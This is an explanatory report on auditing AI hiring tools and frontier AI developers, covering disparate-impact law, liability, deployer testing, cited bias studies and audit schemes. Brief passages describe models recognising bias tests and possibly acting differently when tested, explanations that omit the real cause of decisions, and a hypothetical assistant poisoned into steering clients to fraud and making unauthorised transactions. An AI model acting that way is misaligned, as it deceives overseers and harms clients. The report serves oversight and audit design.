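The critics are right to object to fixed thresholds, since a vendor can retrain a model just to move its impact ratio from 0.79 to 0.81. That justifies using better statistics and asking whether the tool predicts performance, but it is a poor reason to drop disparate impact for software in particular. A model has no intentions, and plaintiffs can rarely prove that its vendor meant to discriminate, as the dismissal of Mobley's intentional discrimination claims illustrates. Without disparate impact, most biased models would therefore break no federal law.

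The retreat has taken away little litigation. Even before the order, the EEOC had never brought its own suit over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Its case against iTutorGroup concerned software with fixed age limits, which is intentional discrimination, and the agency still targets that. Applicants have lost an agency that could investigate an employer at public expense. They can still sue, but winning a disparate-impact case under Title VII can bring them back pay and not compensatory or punitive damages, so few lawyers would take on a single rejected applicant.

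That leaves large group actions as the main federal legal risk from a bad audit. If Lin breaks up the age collective in March, its 15,000 members would have to sue one at a time, and employers and vendors would have much less to fear from a published ratio of 0.6. State law would still apply, and Illinois and California have kept disparate impact liability, but an employer that hires only in New York would mostly face risk from its own state's courts and the city's Commission on Human Rights.

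### Control over use and control over design

The case for holding employers responsible is that they decide how a tool affects people. An employer chooses whether to use the tool, which jobs to use it for, where to set the cut-off and whether anyone reads the rejected applications. The employer also sees who was hired. The same model can produce an impact ratio of 0.9 at a company that interviews half its applicants and 0.5 at one that interviews a tenth. If the vendor were liable for both results, it would be held liable for a choice it didn't make, and employers would have less reason to choose carefully.

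The argument for holding vendors answerable is that they can repair the tool. An employer that finds an impact ratio of 0.6 can lower its cut-off or cancel its licence, but it can't retrain the model, and its competitors will go on using the same one. A vendor can correct the fault for every customer. It can also spread the cost of testing across hundreds of contracts, whereas a small employer has to pay for an audit from a single hiring budget.

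Results from many employers would often show where the fault lies. If 20 employers use a model and all have impact ratios near 0.7, the model is the most likely cause. If 19 have ratios near 0.95 and one has a ratio of 0.6, that employer's settings or applicants are the more likely cause. A rule that divides liability by fault, as Colorado's does, needs this comparison to work well. Each employer has only its own records, so it can't make the comparison itself. Vendors often have the figures to do so, but a court may need years of subpoenas to collect them.

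It therefore seems better to hold both the vendor and the employer liable, with different duties, than to choose between them. The vendor would test each model before selling it, compare results across customers and tell them what it found. The employer would measure outcomes for its own jobs and answer for the cut-offs it sets. Vendors would object that this exposes them to lawsuits over data they don't own, and Workday's contract shows that the objection has a basis. But Workday drafted that contract, and a vendor that faced liability would have a reason to change the terms of its future contracts.

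## Can a deployer's audit check a general-purpose model?

An employer can check how a general-purpose model handles the employer's own applicants, and its tests can be better than the builder's for that purpose. The employer can't establish what the model might do for other customers, and it will probably miss a fault that rarely occurs in its own use.

A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and its builder supplies it to many organisations. The main examples are large language models, which generate text in reply to written instructions. Employers now use them to screen résumés, directly or inside a vendor's product.

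### One model in many systems

The pymetrics models that the Stanford team studied only scored job applicants. A retailer's audit of a language model that ranks résumés covers only that use, though the same model may also summarise medical notes for a hospital and write code for a bank.

Even for résumés, the model is only part of what the employer uses. The employer or its vendor writes standing instructions (the system prompt), adds a job description, and may connect the model to a database or let it send e-mails. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) argue for auditing this whole configuration. They tested four language models on 210 résumés for 14 roles and asked for judgements in six forms, such as a pass or fail, a numerical score, or a choice between two candidates. Scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail verdicts did. When a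 model chose between two candidates, the order of the résumés significantly changed which one it picked. Two employers could therefore get different shortlists from the same model for the same job if one asks for scores and the other for comparisons.

The builder can also change the model after the audit. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which the builder keeps the model but changes its safety filters, default settings or infrastructure, from product drift, in which the builder replaces or withdraws the model behind a name. Either can make the audit out of date without any sign in the published result. New York requires an audit once a year, so an employer might still cite a January result in December, after several such changes. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that compliance documents, too, may describe a model that customers no longer receive.

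Deployers can partly protect themselves. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that they run a standard set of tests on each update and block it if it fails. This works only if the builder lets customers stay on the old version in the meantime. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect unannounced changes. The deployer repeatedly requests a single token (a word or part of one) from the model and checks whether the average probabilities it assigns to tokens have shifted. This method detected changes as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of existing methods.

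The alarm works only if the builder's interface reports those probabilities, and it can't show whether a change affects hiring. A builder that wants to hide a change might also get past outside checks. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites research that found software checks unreliable when someone subtly substitutes one model for another. Still, an alarm could alert an employer when to repeat its audit, which is better than waiting until the next annual audit is due.

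### Four levels of access

The conclusions an auditor can draw about a model depend on how much of it the auditor can examine. The table adapts its categories from Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input.

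| Level of access | What the auditor can use | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the auditor's choice, and the model's outputs | That a failure exists, and how common it is among the inputs tested |
| Controlled internal | Analyses of weights and activations that run on the builder's computers, so that the auditor can't copy the model | Whether the model internally distinguishes men from women, for example, or whether further training brings out a hidden ability |
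| Full internal | The weights themselves | The same, with freedom to run any analysis and repeat it later |
| Documents and staff | Training data, code, internal test results, and help from the people who built the model | Where a fault came from, and what the builder knew and did about it |

Controlled access can be much narrower than this. Some builders might reveal only the probability of each possible output. Access to documents is also separate from the other three levels, since an auditor could read every internal report without running the model.

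Black-box tests can find failures but can't rule them out, because nobody can try every input. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. A black-box auditor can only try many conversations and look for differences. An auditor with internal access can check whether the model's activations reveal if the user is liberal or conservative. If no method can recover this information, the model is unlikely to be acting on it. This would be stronger evidence than a set of conversations, but not proof, because the methods are imperfect.

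*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. Auditors can't determine how a model behaves from its training data and code, because developers can get very different models from the same data. Black-box audits test the model itself, and auditors can reuse the tests when the developer changes the model's design. But the paper accepts that these tests reveal nothing about the developer's intentions or methods, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than the titles suggest. Black-box access is often enough to test for disparate impact, which concerns outcomes, but not to support a claim that a model can't help anyone build a weapon.

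Deployers that reach a model through its builder's programming interface normally have black-box access and whatever documents the builder publishes. EU law requires builders to supply documents to vendors, but not to employers that buy a finished tool. Specialist evaluators often get little more. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside access to the most advanced systems is often black-box and at the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

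An employer that runs an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights the builder has published, is better off because it has full access to the model's internals and the builder can't change its copy. But it usually still lacks the training data, and few employers have staff who could analyse the weights.

### What a deployer can observe

A deployer has a record of real use, which most outside auditors lack. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm has the prompts, the documents the assistant retrieved, and a log of its actions in other software. These show that the firm's policy checks ran as configured, and that a suspicious document in its database can't by itself reproduce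 the behaviour. The builder, which has the training records, links the behaviour to poisoned training examples. A regulator with only the outputs can show a pattern of harm but not its cause, and it learns that the builder has already updated the model.

The firm could get that far only because it had kept logs. The full text a model receives, including any retrieved documents, is usually lost unless the deployer saves it. An employer that saved only the final rankings could later count who advanced but would struggle to work out why the model had rejected someone.

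| Question | Can an employer answer it from its own use? | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Do applicants of each sex and race advance at similar rates? | Yes, if it knows their sex and race | |
| How often does the model misread a résumé? | Yes, if people check a large enough sample | |
| What caused an incident? | Partly, from its logs | The builder's training and update records |
| Did the training data contain biased material? | No | Access to the data |
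| Could the model help someone carry out a cyberattack? | No | Tests with the safety filters off, and further training to bring out hidden abilities |
| Do its safeguards work for other customers? | No | Tests in those customers' systems |
| Does the model behave differently when someone is testing it? | Partly, by comparing tests with real use | Disguised tests and internal access |

An employer's records are unlikely to contain evidence about cyberattacks. If the employer asked the model for help with one, the model might refuse because of a safety filter rather than a lack of ability. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators therefore benefit from versions of the model without filters or safety training. A refusal in the employer's system also wouldn't show that the safeguards work at a company with a different system prompt and different connected software.

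Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which is a practical problem for hiring audits too. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five current models to rank four applicants whose files were identical except for names that suggested different races. The models ranked them as equal every time. When later asked what the request had been for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time without prompting. A test that always produces a tie can't measure bias, but these results don't prove that the models were hiding a preference, because they also ranked applicants as equal when the files differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood.

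When the applicants also differed in quality, the models' output included an unprompted remark that the request was a fairness test in only 2% of cases. An employer's ordinary records should be even harder to recognise as a test, because nobody created them for testing. If a model treated groups equally in obvious tests but unequally among comparable real applicants, the employer would have reason to distrust the tests.

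### How an employer's own prompt can create bias

Deployers have a large advantage over builders because a model can treat applicants equally in a standard test but unequally in an employer's system. Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* by changing the names on résumés to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero.

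The researchers then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location, and a description of its culture from Meta's public careers page. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, consistently favouring Black and female applicants. The racial gap for one model, Mistral Small, grew from 2 points to 11. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

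The gaps depended on combinations of prompt conditions that would be hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered yes or no with Meta's description in the prompt. Asking the models to reason first removed the gaps. Telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought the gaps back, although that test used an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.

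To find these gaps in advance, a builder would have had to guess the description, the form of the answer and the hiring rate. An employer could have found them by testing its own prompt. Reading the model's explanations would not have revealed them. The researchers examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or sex.

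The effect of such a gap on a New York audit depends on the share of applicants who advance. If 50% of one group and 62% of the other advanced, the impact ratio would be 0.81, just above the four-fifths threshold. At 18% and 30%, the same 12-point gap would give a ratio of 0.60.

A deployer can find a gap like this more easily than it can fix it, since the instructions not to discriminate had already failed. Karvonen and Marks succeeded by editing the activations. They compared average activations for the two racial groups to find a direction, u, along which the model represented race. They then calculated the midpoint, b, between the two groups' averages on that direction, and moved every activation, v, to the midpoint:

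v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If one group averaged 10 on this direction and the other averaged 4, the edit would set everyone to 7. The researchers made a similar edit for sex and applied both throughout the model. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The researchers could make these edits only to open-weight models, so an employer that uses a commercial model would have to ask the builder to make them.

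Builders can fairly reply that they could test hundreds of realistic prompts, while many small employers would test none. The builders' tests would catch more faults than testing simple prompts alone. But they would give an employer results only for prompts resembling its own, and Karvonen and Marks found that small differences between prompts can greatly affect the results.

### Results from newer models

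Builders have released newer models since Karvonen and Marks ran their tests, and results for one generation are a poor guide to the next. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) tested eight early models on applications for teaching jobs in Texas. The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to women and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants.

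*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 14 models released between 2023 and 2026, using 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, advanced applications with white-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding ones. None of the later models significantly favoured white names, and seven clearly favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. Among OpenAI's models, the 2.1-point gap in favour of white names became a 0.6-point gap in favour of Black names, then no significant gap in GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026. An employer that upgraded its model but relied on its old audit could have been wrong about which group the model favoured.

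Vohra and Ravikiran also found little sign of bias by name in models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They planned 36 comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage, and none remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. A candidate's position in the list affected rankings about as much as any racial difference they measured. Roy and colleagues likewise found little or no bias by name, including for Indian surnames associated with particular castes.

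These results are encouraging, but the models in Karvonen and Marks's study also looked fair under simple prompts, and Vohra and Ravikiran used only minimal ones. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether adding a company's careers page to the prompt would still produce a gap in the newer models. An employer can test this with its own careers page at little cost.

Names are also only one clue to an applicant's background. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,100 résumés for jobs in Singapore, all without names. Versions of the same résumé differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models could still identify an applicant's ethnicity and sex with high accuracy, using mostly languages for ethnicity and hobbies and activities for sex. They tended to favour details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. An employer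 that removes names before screening could easily think it has solved the problem, even though the rest of the résumé gives the same information.

An audit's result can also depend on what the employer asks the model for. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary, recommend jobs and write a short assessment. In every combination of model and recruiter role, the average salary estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. The recommended jobs differed only slightly in how managerial they were, so an employer that checked only those would have missed most of the difference. The male and female versions also used different adjectives, such as "decisive" and "empathetic", so the name, title and pronouns explain only part of the salary gap.

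Other experiments changed the job advertisement or the country. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models were tested, and advertisements that stressed assertive qualities lowered female candidates' scores. That effect came mainly from explicit labels of the candidate's group, which few real applications contain. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models favoured women on Japanese-style résumés, and that instructing the models to be fair did not prevent this.

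An employer running its own paired test needs a lot of pairs. In Gao and colleagues' data for GPT-3.5, the two names received different decisions in only 5.8% of pairs. The decisions favored the White name in 953 of these pairs and the Black name in 443. At these rates, an employer that tried 200 pairs would expect about 12 with different decisions, split perhaps eight to four. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 39% of the time. With 2,000 pairs, the expected split would be about 79 to 37, and a fair coin would produce one at least that uneven less than once in 1,000 tries. Employers can create the pairs from past applications without a vendor's records, so the test avoids the main obstacle New York's auditors faced.

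No matter how many pairs it tries, an employer can't see whether other companies' models reject the same people, as happened in the pymetrics data. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training, the stage in which builders teach a model to follow instructions. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, partly because the models got better at picking the same well-qualified candidates. But post-training also made them less likely to choose older applicants, and the rate of consistent rejection ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups.

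### A fault that occurs once in 50,000 uses

Suppose a model occasionally mixes up two applicants' files and reports one person's criminal conviction as another's. It does this once in 50,000 uses, and 1,000 deployers each examine 5,000 uses. The chance that any one of them sees the fault is

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^5,000 ≈ 9.5%

About 905 deployers would see no cases, 90 would see one, and five would see two or more. A deployer that saw a single case might reasonably dismiss it as a fluke. Together, the 1,000 deployers would examine five million uses and expect to find 100 cases. If they found exactly 100, they could say with 95% confidence that the rate was between 1 in 41,000 and 1 in 61,000.

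The 905 deployers that found nothing can't conclude that the fault doesn't exist. They can't rule out a fault rate as high as about 1 in 1,700, because at that rate 5,000 uses would still produce no faults 5% of the time ((1 − p)^5,000 = 0.05, where p is the fault rate). The true rate in this example is 30 times lower.

| Uses examined without finding a fault | Rates ruled out with 95% confidence |
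|---|---|
| 500 | Above 1 in 170 |
| 5,000 | Above 1 in 1,700 |
| 150,000 | Above 1 in 50,000 |
| 5 million | Above 1 in 1.7 million |

These figures assume that reviewers notice every fault. If they noticed only half, each deployer's chance of finding one would fall to about 5%, and 5,000 clean uses would rule out only rates above about 1 in 830. Similarly, if the builder updated the model halfway through the 5,000 uses, only the last 2,500 would be evidence about the current version.

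The calculation also assumes that the fault is equally likely everywhere. Suppose instead that it occurs only when the model connects to an applicant database that ten of the 1,000 deployers use, and that it affects one in 500 of their uses.

| | Fault spread evenly | Fault tied to one database |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 1 in 50,000 for everyone | 1 in 500 for ten deployers, none for the rest |
| Expected cases in the pooled records | 100 | 100 |
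| Deployers expected to see at least one case | About 95 | Ten |
| Chance that an affected deployer sees one | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |

Separate audits would work well for the database fault, because each of the ten affected deployers would expect to see ten cases, but 90% of deployers would miss the evenly spread fault. Pooling the deployers' reports would reveal both faults, and could also identify the database as the likely cause of the first if the reports listed each deployer's connected software.

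### What a deployer can claim, and what shared reports would add

A deployer's audit can support narrow claims that specify the model version, the configuration, the period and the amount of evidence. An employer could say, "From March to May, we checked 5,000 rankings by this version with this prompt and found no mixed-up files, so the rate was probably below 1 in 1,700." It could also publish selection rates for its own applicants, or report that its system treated a specific set of paired résumés alike. The employer could not claim that the model is unbiased or that it is safe for a hospital to use.

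Shared incident reports would let deployers find rarer faults and see when an apparent fluke had also happened elsewhere. The EU AI Act contains part of such a system. As Dehghantanha and Homayoun explain, a deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must tell the provider and the authorities. But many faults worth counting, such as a single strange ranking, would probably not qualify as serious.

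The reports would also need to include how many uses each deployer had checked. A hundred cases would be a rate of 1 in 50,000 if deployers had checked five million uses, but 1 in five million if they had checked 500 million. Deployers that checked and found no cases would have to report too. Without them, the database would lack a denominator, the same gap that prevents anyone from calculating the compliance rate for New York's hiring law. Some deployers would presumably withhold embarrassing cases, as some New York employers have withheld audits.

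Deployers also can't always tell which version of a model they were using when a fault occurred. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for model version attestation, a verifiable, time-stamped record that links an output to the exact model and settings that produced it. When the builder runs the model on its own computers, it would have to supply much of this record, so deployers could not create a reliable shared database without its help.

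Incident reports would be much less useful for finding bias, because a single biased rejection usually looks like any other rejection. Deployers would also need to share selection rates by sex and race, with each employer's figures kept separate because pooled data can hide a disparity at one employer.

Even a complete database would cover only what deployers had used the model for. If none of the 1,000 deployers had asked the model for help with a cyberattack, their five million records would contain no evidence about whether it could help with one.

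## Would audits of the builders avoid the same failures?

Audits of the builders would avoid some of New York's failures. Outsiders can identify the companies that train the largest models far more easily than the employers that rely on a score, and the builder's auditor does not have to get records from a client's supplier. But under most current schemes the builder still chooses its own assessor and often writes the standard too. Illinois's audits don't start until 2028, and the companies in the White House accord have until the end of December 2026 to hire auditors, so a comparison with New York has to rely mainly on the written rules.

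### Four schemes for frontier developers

A frontier developer is a builder that trains the most advanced general-purpose models. Illinois was the first US state to require large frontier developers to get a yearly independent audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with the frontier laws of California and New York State, which rely on builders to assess and disclose their own risks.

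The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Each large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces these risks. An auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework and met the act's publication duties.

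The White House accord is looser. Six companies signed it in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes its four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026) points out that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) sets out the dates the companies agreed in December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board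 committee to review compliance.

Builders can sign the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to models that the act treats as posing systemic risk, generally those trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Signatories commit to having independent outside evaluators test such a model, in addition to testing it themselves. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. These evaluations test a model for particular risks, so they are narrower than an audit of a company's practices.

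A bill in the US Senate would have the government do the testing. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, and it has not become law. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and ban developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part.

| | Illinois | White House accord | EU code of practice | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
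|---|---|---|---|---|
| What decides who is covered | Computing power and revenue | The company's signature | The AI Act defines the models; builders choose whether to sign | Computing power |
| Who chooses the assessor | The builder, which also pays | The builder | The builder | The Department of Energy runs the programme |
| What the assessor may see | "All materials reasonably necessary", under the builder's security rules | The December commitments set no terms | Enough of the model to run the tests, including versions with fewer safeguards where appropriate | Code, training data and weights, on request |
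| Who publishes | The builder, with redactions | The December commitments include no duty to publish | The builder reports to the EU's AI Office and publishes summaries where necessary | The department reports results to the developer |
| What follows a bad result | A fine, if the builder broke the act or its own framework | The December commitments set no consequence | The builder must reduce an unacceptable risk before it proceeds | The bill sets no pass mark |

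### Which companies have to be audited

Illinois uses two thresholds to decide who needs an audit. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and a large frontier developer is a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Later training counts towards the calculation total. If a builder uses 8 × 10^25 calculations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune it, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model.

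A New York employer can avoid the hiring law by deciding that its recruiters give a score too little weight for the law to apply. A builder can't use its own judgment to change last year's revenue. It could understate its computing power, which outsiders can only estimate, but few companies could plausibly be near the threshold.

Illinois also partly solves the problem of not knowing how many companies the law covers. From January 2027, large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, which must publish a list of those that have filed. If the list had eight companies and only five had posted an audit by the end of 2028, anyone could ask the other three for theirs. A company that should have filed but didn't would be missing from the list, and the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day, less than New York City's maximum of $1,500 for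 unlawful use of a hiring tool. But a regulator or journalist could notice one missing AI company much more easily than one missing employer among thousands.

Computing power and revenue, however, are imperfect signs of danger. A company with $400 million in revenue needs no audit even if its model is as capable as a larger rival's. A builder that finds a more efficient training method may produce the same model with fewer than 10^26 calculations. New York's definition has the opposite weakness. It depends on how much a tool influences a decision, which matters a great deal to applicants, but outsiders can't observe that influence.

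The accord covers the six companies that signed it, so nobody can dispute its scope, but it places no duty on anyone else. It probably wouldn't let the signatories avoid Illinois's audits, because the state's act allows builders to comply through equivalent federal rules only if those rules *require* independent audits.

### The builder as the auditor's client

Illinois has somewhat stronger rules on independence than New York City. A builder and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the builder may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must name the people who did the audit, disclose any conflicts of interest, and describe the methods and the kind of information reviewed.

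These rules still let a builder replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes. The act doesn't limit how long an auditor can serve or stop the auditor from selling the builder advice. It also leaves the builder to judge whether an auditor is competent.

The act also doesn't require a builder to disclose that it dismissed an auditor. Suppose an auditor warns in October that it will report serious deviations from the builder's framework. The builder ends the contract, hires a second auditor and publishes a clean report the following spring. Under US securities law, a public company that changes the auditor of its accounts must announce the change within four business days and report certain disagreements with the former auditor. Illinois could add a similar rule at almost no cost, and it would expose the "opinion shopping" that Gerchick and colleagues want future laws to prevent.

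The state may still learn of such a case from the builder's staff. The act bars builders from retaliating against employees who handle safety risks and report a violation. New York's enforcement depends on candidates who rarely know that a tool has scored them, whereas a risk manager would probably know why an auditor left. But the act's protection doesn't mention the auditor's staff, whom the builder may bind to confidentiality.

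The accord borrows its general design from corporate finance. Management sets up controls, an outside auditor examines them, and an independent committee of the board reviews compliance. Each company's deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before its deadline for having minimum standards in place for the auditor to check. An auditor could use that month to help write the standards, but it would then be auditing its own advice. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

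Illinois has a similar gap. A builder must retain an auditor every year and publish within 30 days of receiving the report, but the act sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver it.

A state could instead assign auditors and pay them from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, where pollution auditors became much more truthful. Illinois already has a way to collect the money, because it charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the act. A shortage of qualified auditors would make this arrangement difficult. If four firms could do the work and six builders needed it, every auditor would soon know the secrets of several competitors. Builders would have reason to object, and the state would have to bar auditors from moving staff between rival clients.

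### What the builder's auditor can examine

Auditors in New York had trouble with vendors because they had no contract with them. A builder's auditor has a contract with the company that holds the model, the training records and the internal test results. Illinois also requires the builder to give its auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. If the builder withheld a document, the auditor could cite the statute, which New York's auditors couldn't do against a vendor.

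The Illinois General Assembly let builders restrict auditors' note-taking, copying and removal of materials, and require them to read documents on site. These limits make sense for a file that describes how to steal a model's weights. They are harder to justify for ordinary test results, because an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a disputed finding a year later, and a second auditor can't easily check the work.

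It is also unclear whether "materials" includes the model itself. An auditor can confirm from documents that a builder ran the tests it promised, but may need to run the model with its safeguards off to find out whether those tests would catch a dangerous ability. The auditor could argue that such access is reasonably necessary, and the builder could reply that the act calls for an audit of compliance, for which its test logs are enough.

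The EU code is more specific about testing the model itself. It calls for evaluators to have access suited to the risk they are testing, which can include access to the model's internal activations and to versions of it with the fewest safeguards. It gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations, far more than two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. An evaluator under the code may learn more than an Illinois auditor about what a model can do, but less about whether the company's staff follow its procedures.

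### A standard that the builder writes

New York's hiring law sets no maximum disparity. The Illinois act has a related gap, because the auditor measures a builder largely against the builder's own framework. The act lists ten topics that the framework must cover, including how the builder decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from using its models internally. The act doesn't set the level of danger at which a builder must act.

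Suppose two builders use the same test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Builder C promises not to release a model that completes more than 20% of the test, and Builder D sets its limit at 60%. Each releases a model that completes 40%. An auditor should report that Builder C broke its framework, but could give Builder D a clean report for an equally capable model. Builder C could have avoided the violation by setting a higher limit.

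A builder can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Builder C had raised its limit to 60% before the release, it would also have complied. The public would at least see the change. That matters more here than in hiring, because a few journalists and researchers read these frameworks closely, while few job applicants read impact ratios.

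Even so, an unfavorable audit has more legal force in Illinois than in New York City. A builder that fails to follow its own framework violates the act, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Those maximums are about 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, which earns just over $500 million, and they are trivial for the largest builders. The act also prohibits builders from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't require them to follow the auditor's recommendations or withdraw a model, and private citizens can't sue under it.

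Signatories of the EU code also define their own levels of acceptable risk, but they commit not to proceed with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. The EU AI Act backs this commitment by allowing the European Commission to fine a builder up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict a model or have it withdrawn.

Builders have a reasonable argument for writing their own frameworks. Tests for dangerous abilities become outdated within months, and a threshold that a legislature fixed in 2026 might be useless by 2028. That is a reason to leave the details out of the statute, but it doesn't rule out having a public body set a minimum and revise it every year, as accounting bodies do for companies' accounts.

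### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 proposal led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), tries to show how deep an audit goes. AVERI is a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier developers but does not sell them. The proposal defines such an audit as a rigorous check of a builder's safety and security claims by an outsider with secure access to non-public information. The auditor would also compare the builder's systems and practices with relevant standards.

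The proposal grades audits from AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) to AAL-4. An AAL-1 audit examines particular systems for a limited time and is close to the best of current practice. Higher levels require more access and cover more of the company. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the builder tries to deceive the auditor. AVERI recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced builders.

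Labels like these would have been useful in New York, where vendors advertised quick, simple calculations as proof of fairness. A customer who saw "AAL-1" would know that the auditor had not looked for deception. The level describes only how thorough the audit was, so the customer would still need the findings to judge how safe the model is.

Illinois has no such scale, so its audits might vary widely. One auditor could spend two weeks reading policies while another spent three months interviewing staff and repeating tests, and both could sign a report of substantial compliance. The act requires each report to describe its method, which will let experts tell the two audits apart, but a hospital or employer choosing a model probably won't read the description.

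Deeper audits would require giving more people access to systems that thieves and foreign governments want to break into, and some of the methods AAL-4 would need don't exist yet. A builder could fairly object to giving continuous access to an auditor whose computers are less secure than the builder's. Having the auditor work on the builder's machines reduces that risk, but the auditor must then trust equipment that the builder controls.

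### A public register and a standard format

*Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick and colleagues, found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 used applicant-tracking software. Much of that software may fall outside New York's law, so the gap doesn't measure violations. The paper's ten recommendations include having employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would post them all on one page. Employers would also post each year's audit at a predictable web address and keep the old ones online.

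A register like this would stop companies from quietly replacing an unfavourable report. To catch employers that never had an audit, Gerchick and colleagues recommend that companies register a compliant audit before they use a tool. Using a tool without a registered audit would then itself be a violation. Investigators would still have to decide whether the law covered the tool.

Registering builders' audits would take little work because there are few builders. Illinois already receives a redacted copy of each report, and the agency could post that copy beside its list of developers. As the act stands, each builder posts the report on its own website.

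The main objection is the need for secrecy. An audit that explained how to bypass a model's safeguards would help attackers, and one that described training methods would help competitors. Illinois lets builders redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they describe and justify what they removed as far as those concerns permit. The rule is sensible, but the builder decides what to redact, and the copy that the state receives or can request is also redacted. A builder could black out an embarrassing finding as a security risk, and the state could judge that decision only by the builder's justification.

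The obvious remedy is to let a few state officials read the full report. Builders would object that a state agency may leak it or be hacked. To reduce that risk, officials could read the report at the builder's office, under the same restrictions as the auditor, and take away only their decision on whether the redactions were justified. The act already exempts unredacted reports from public-records requests if the state obtains them.

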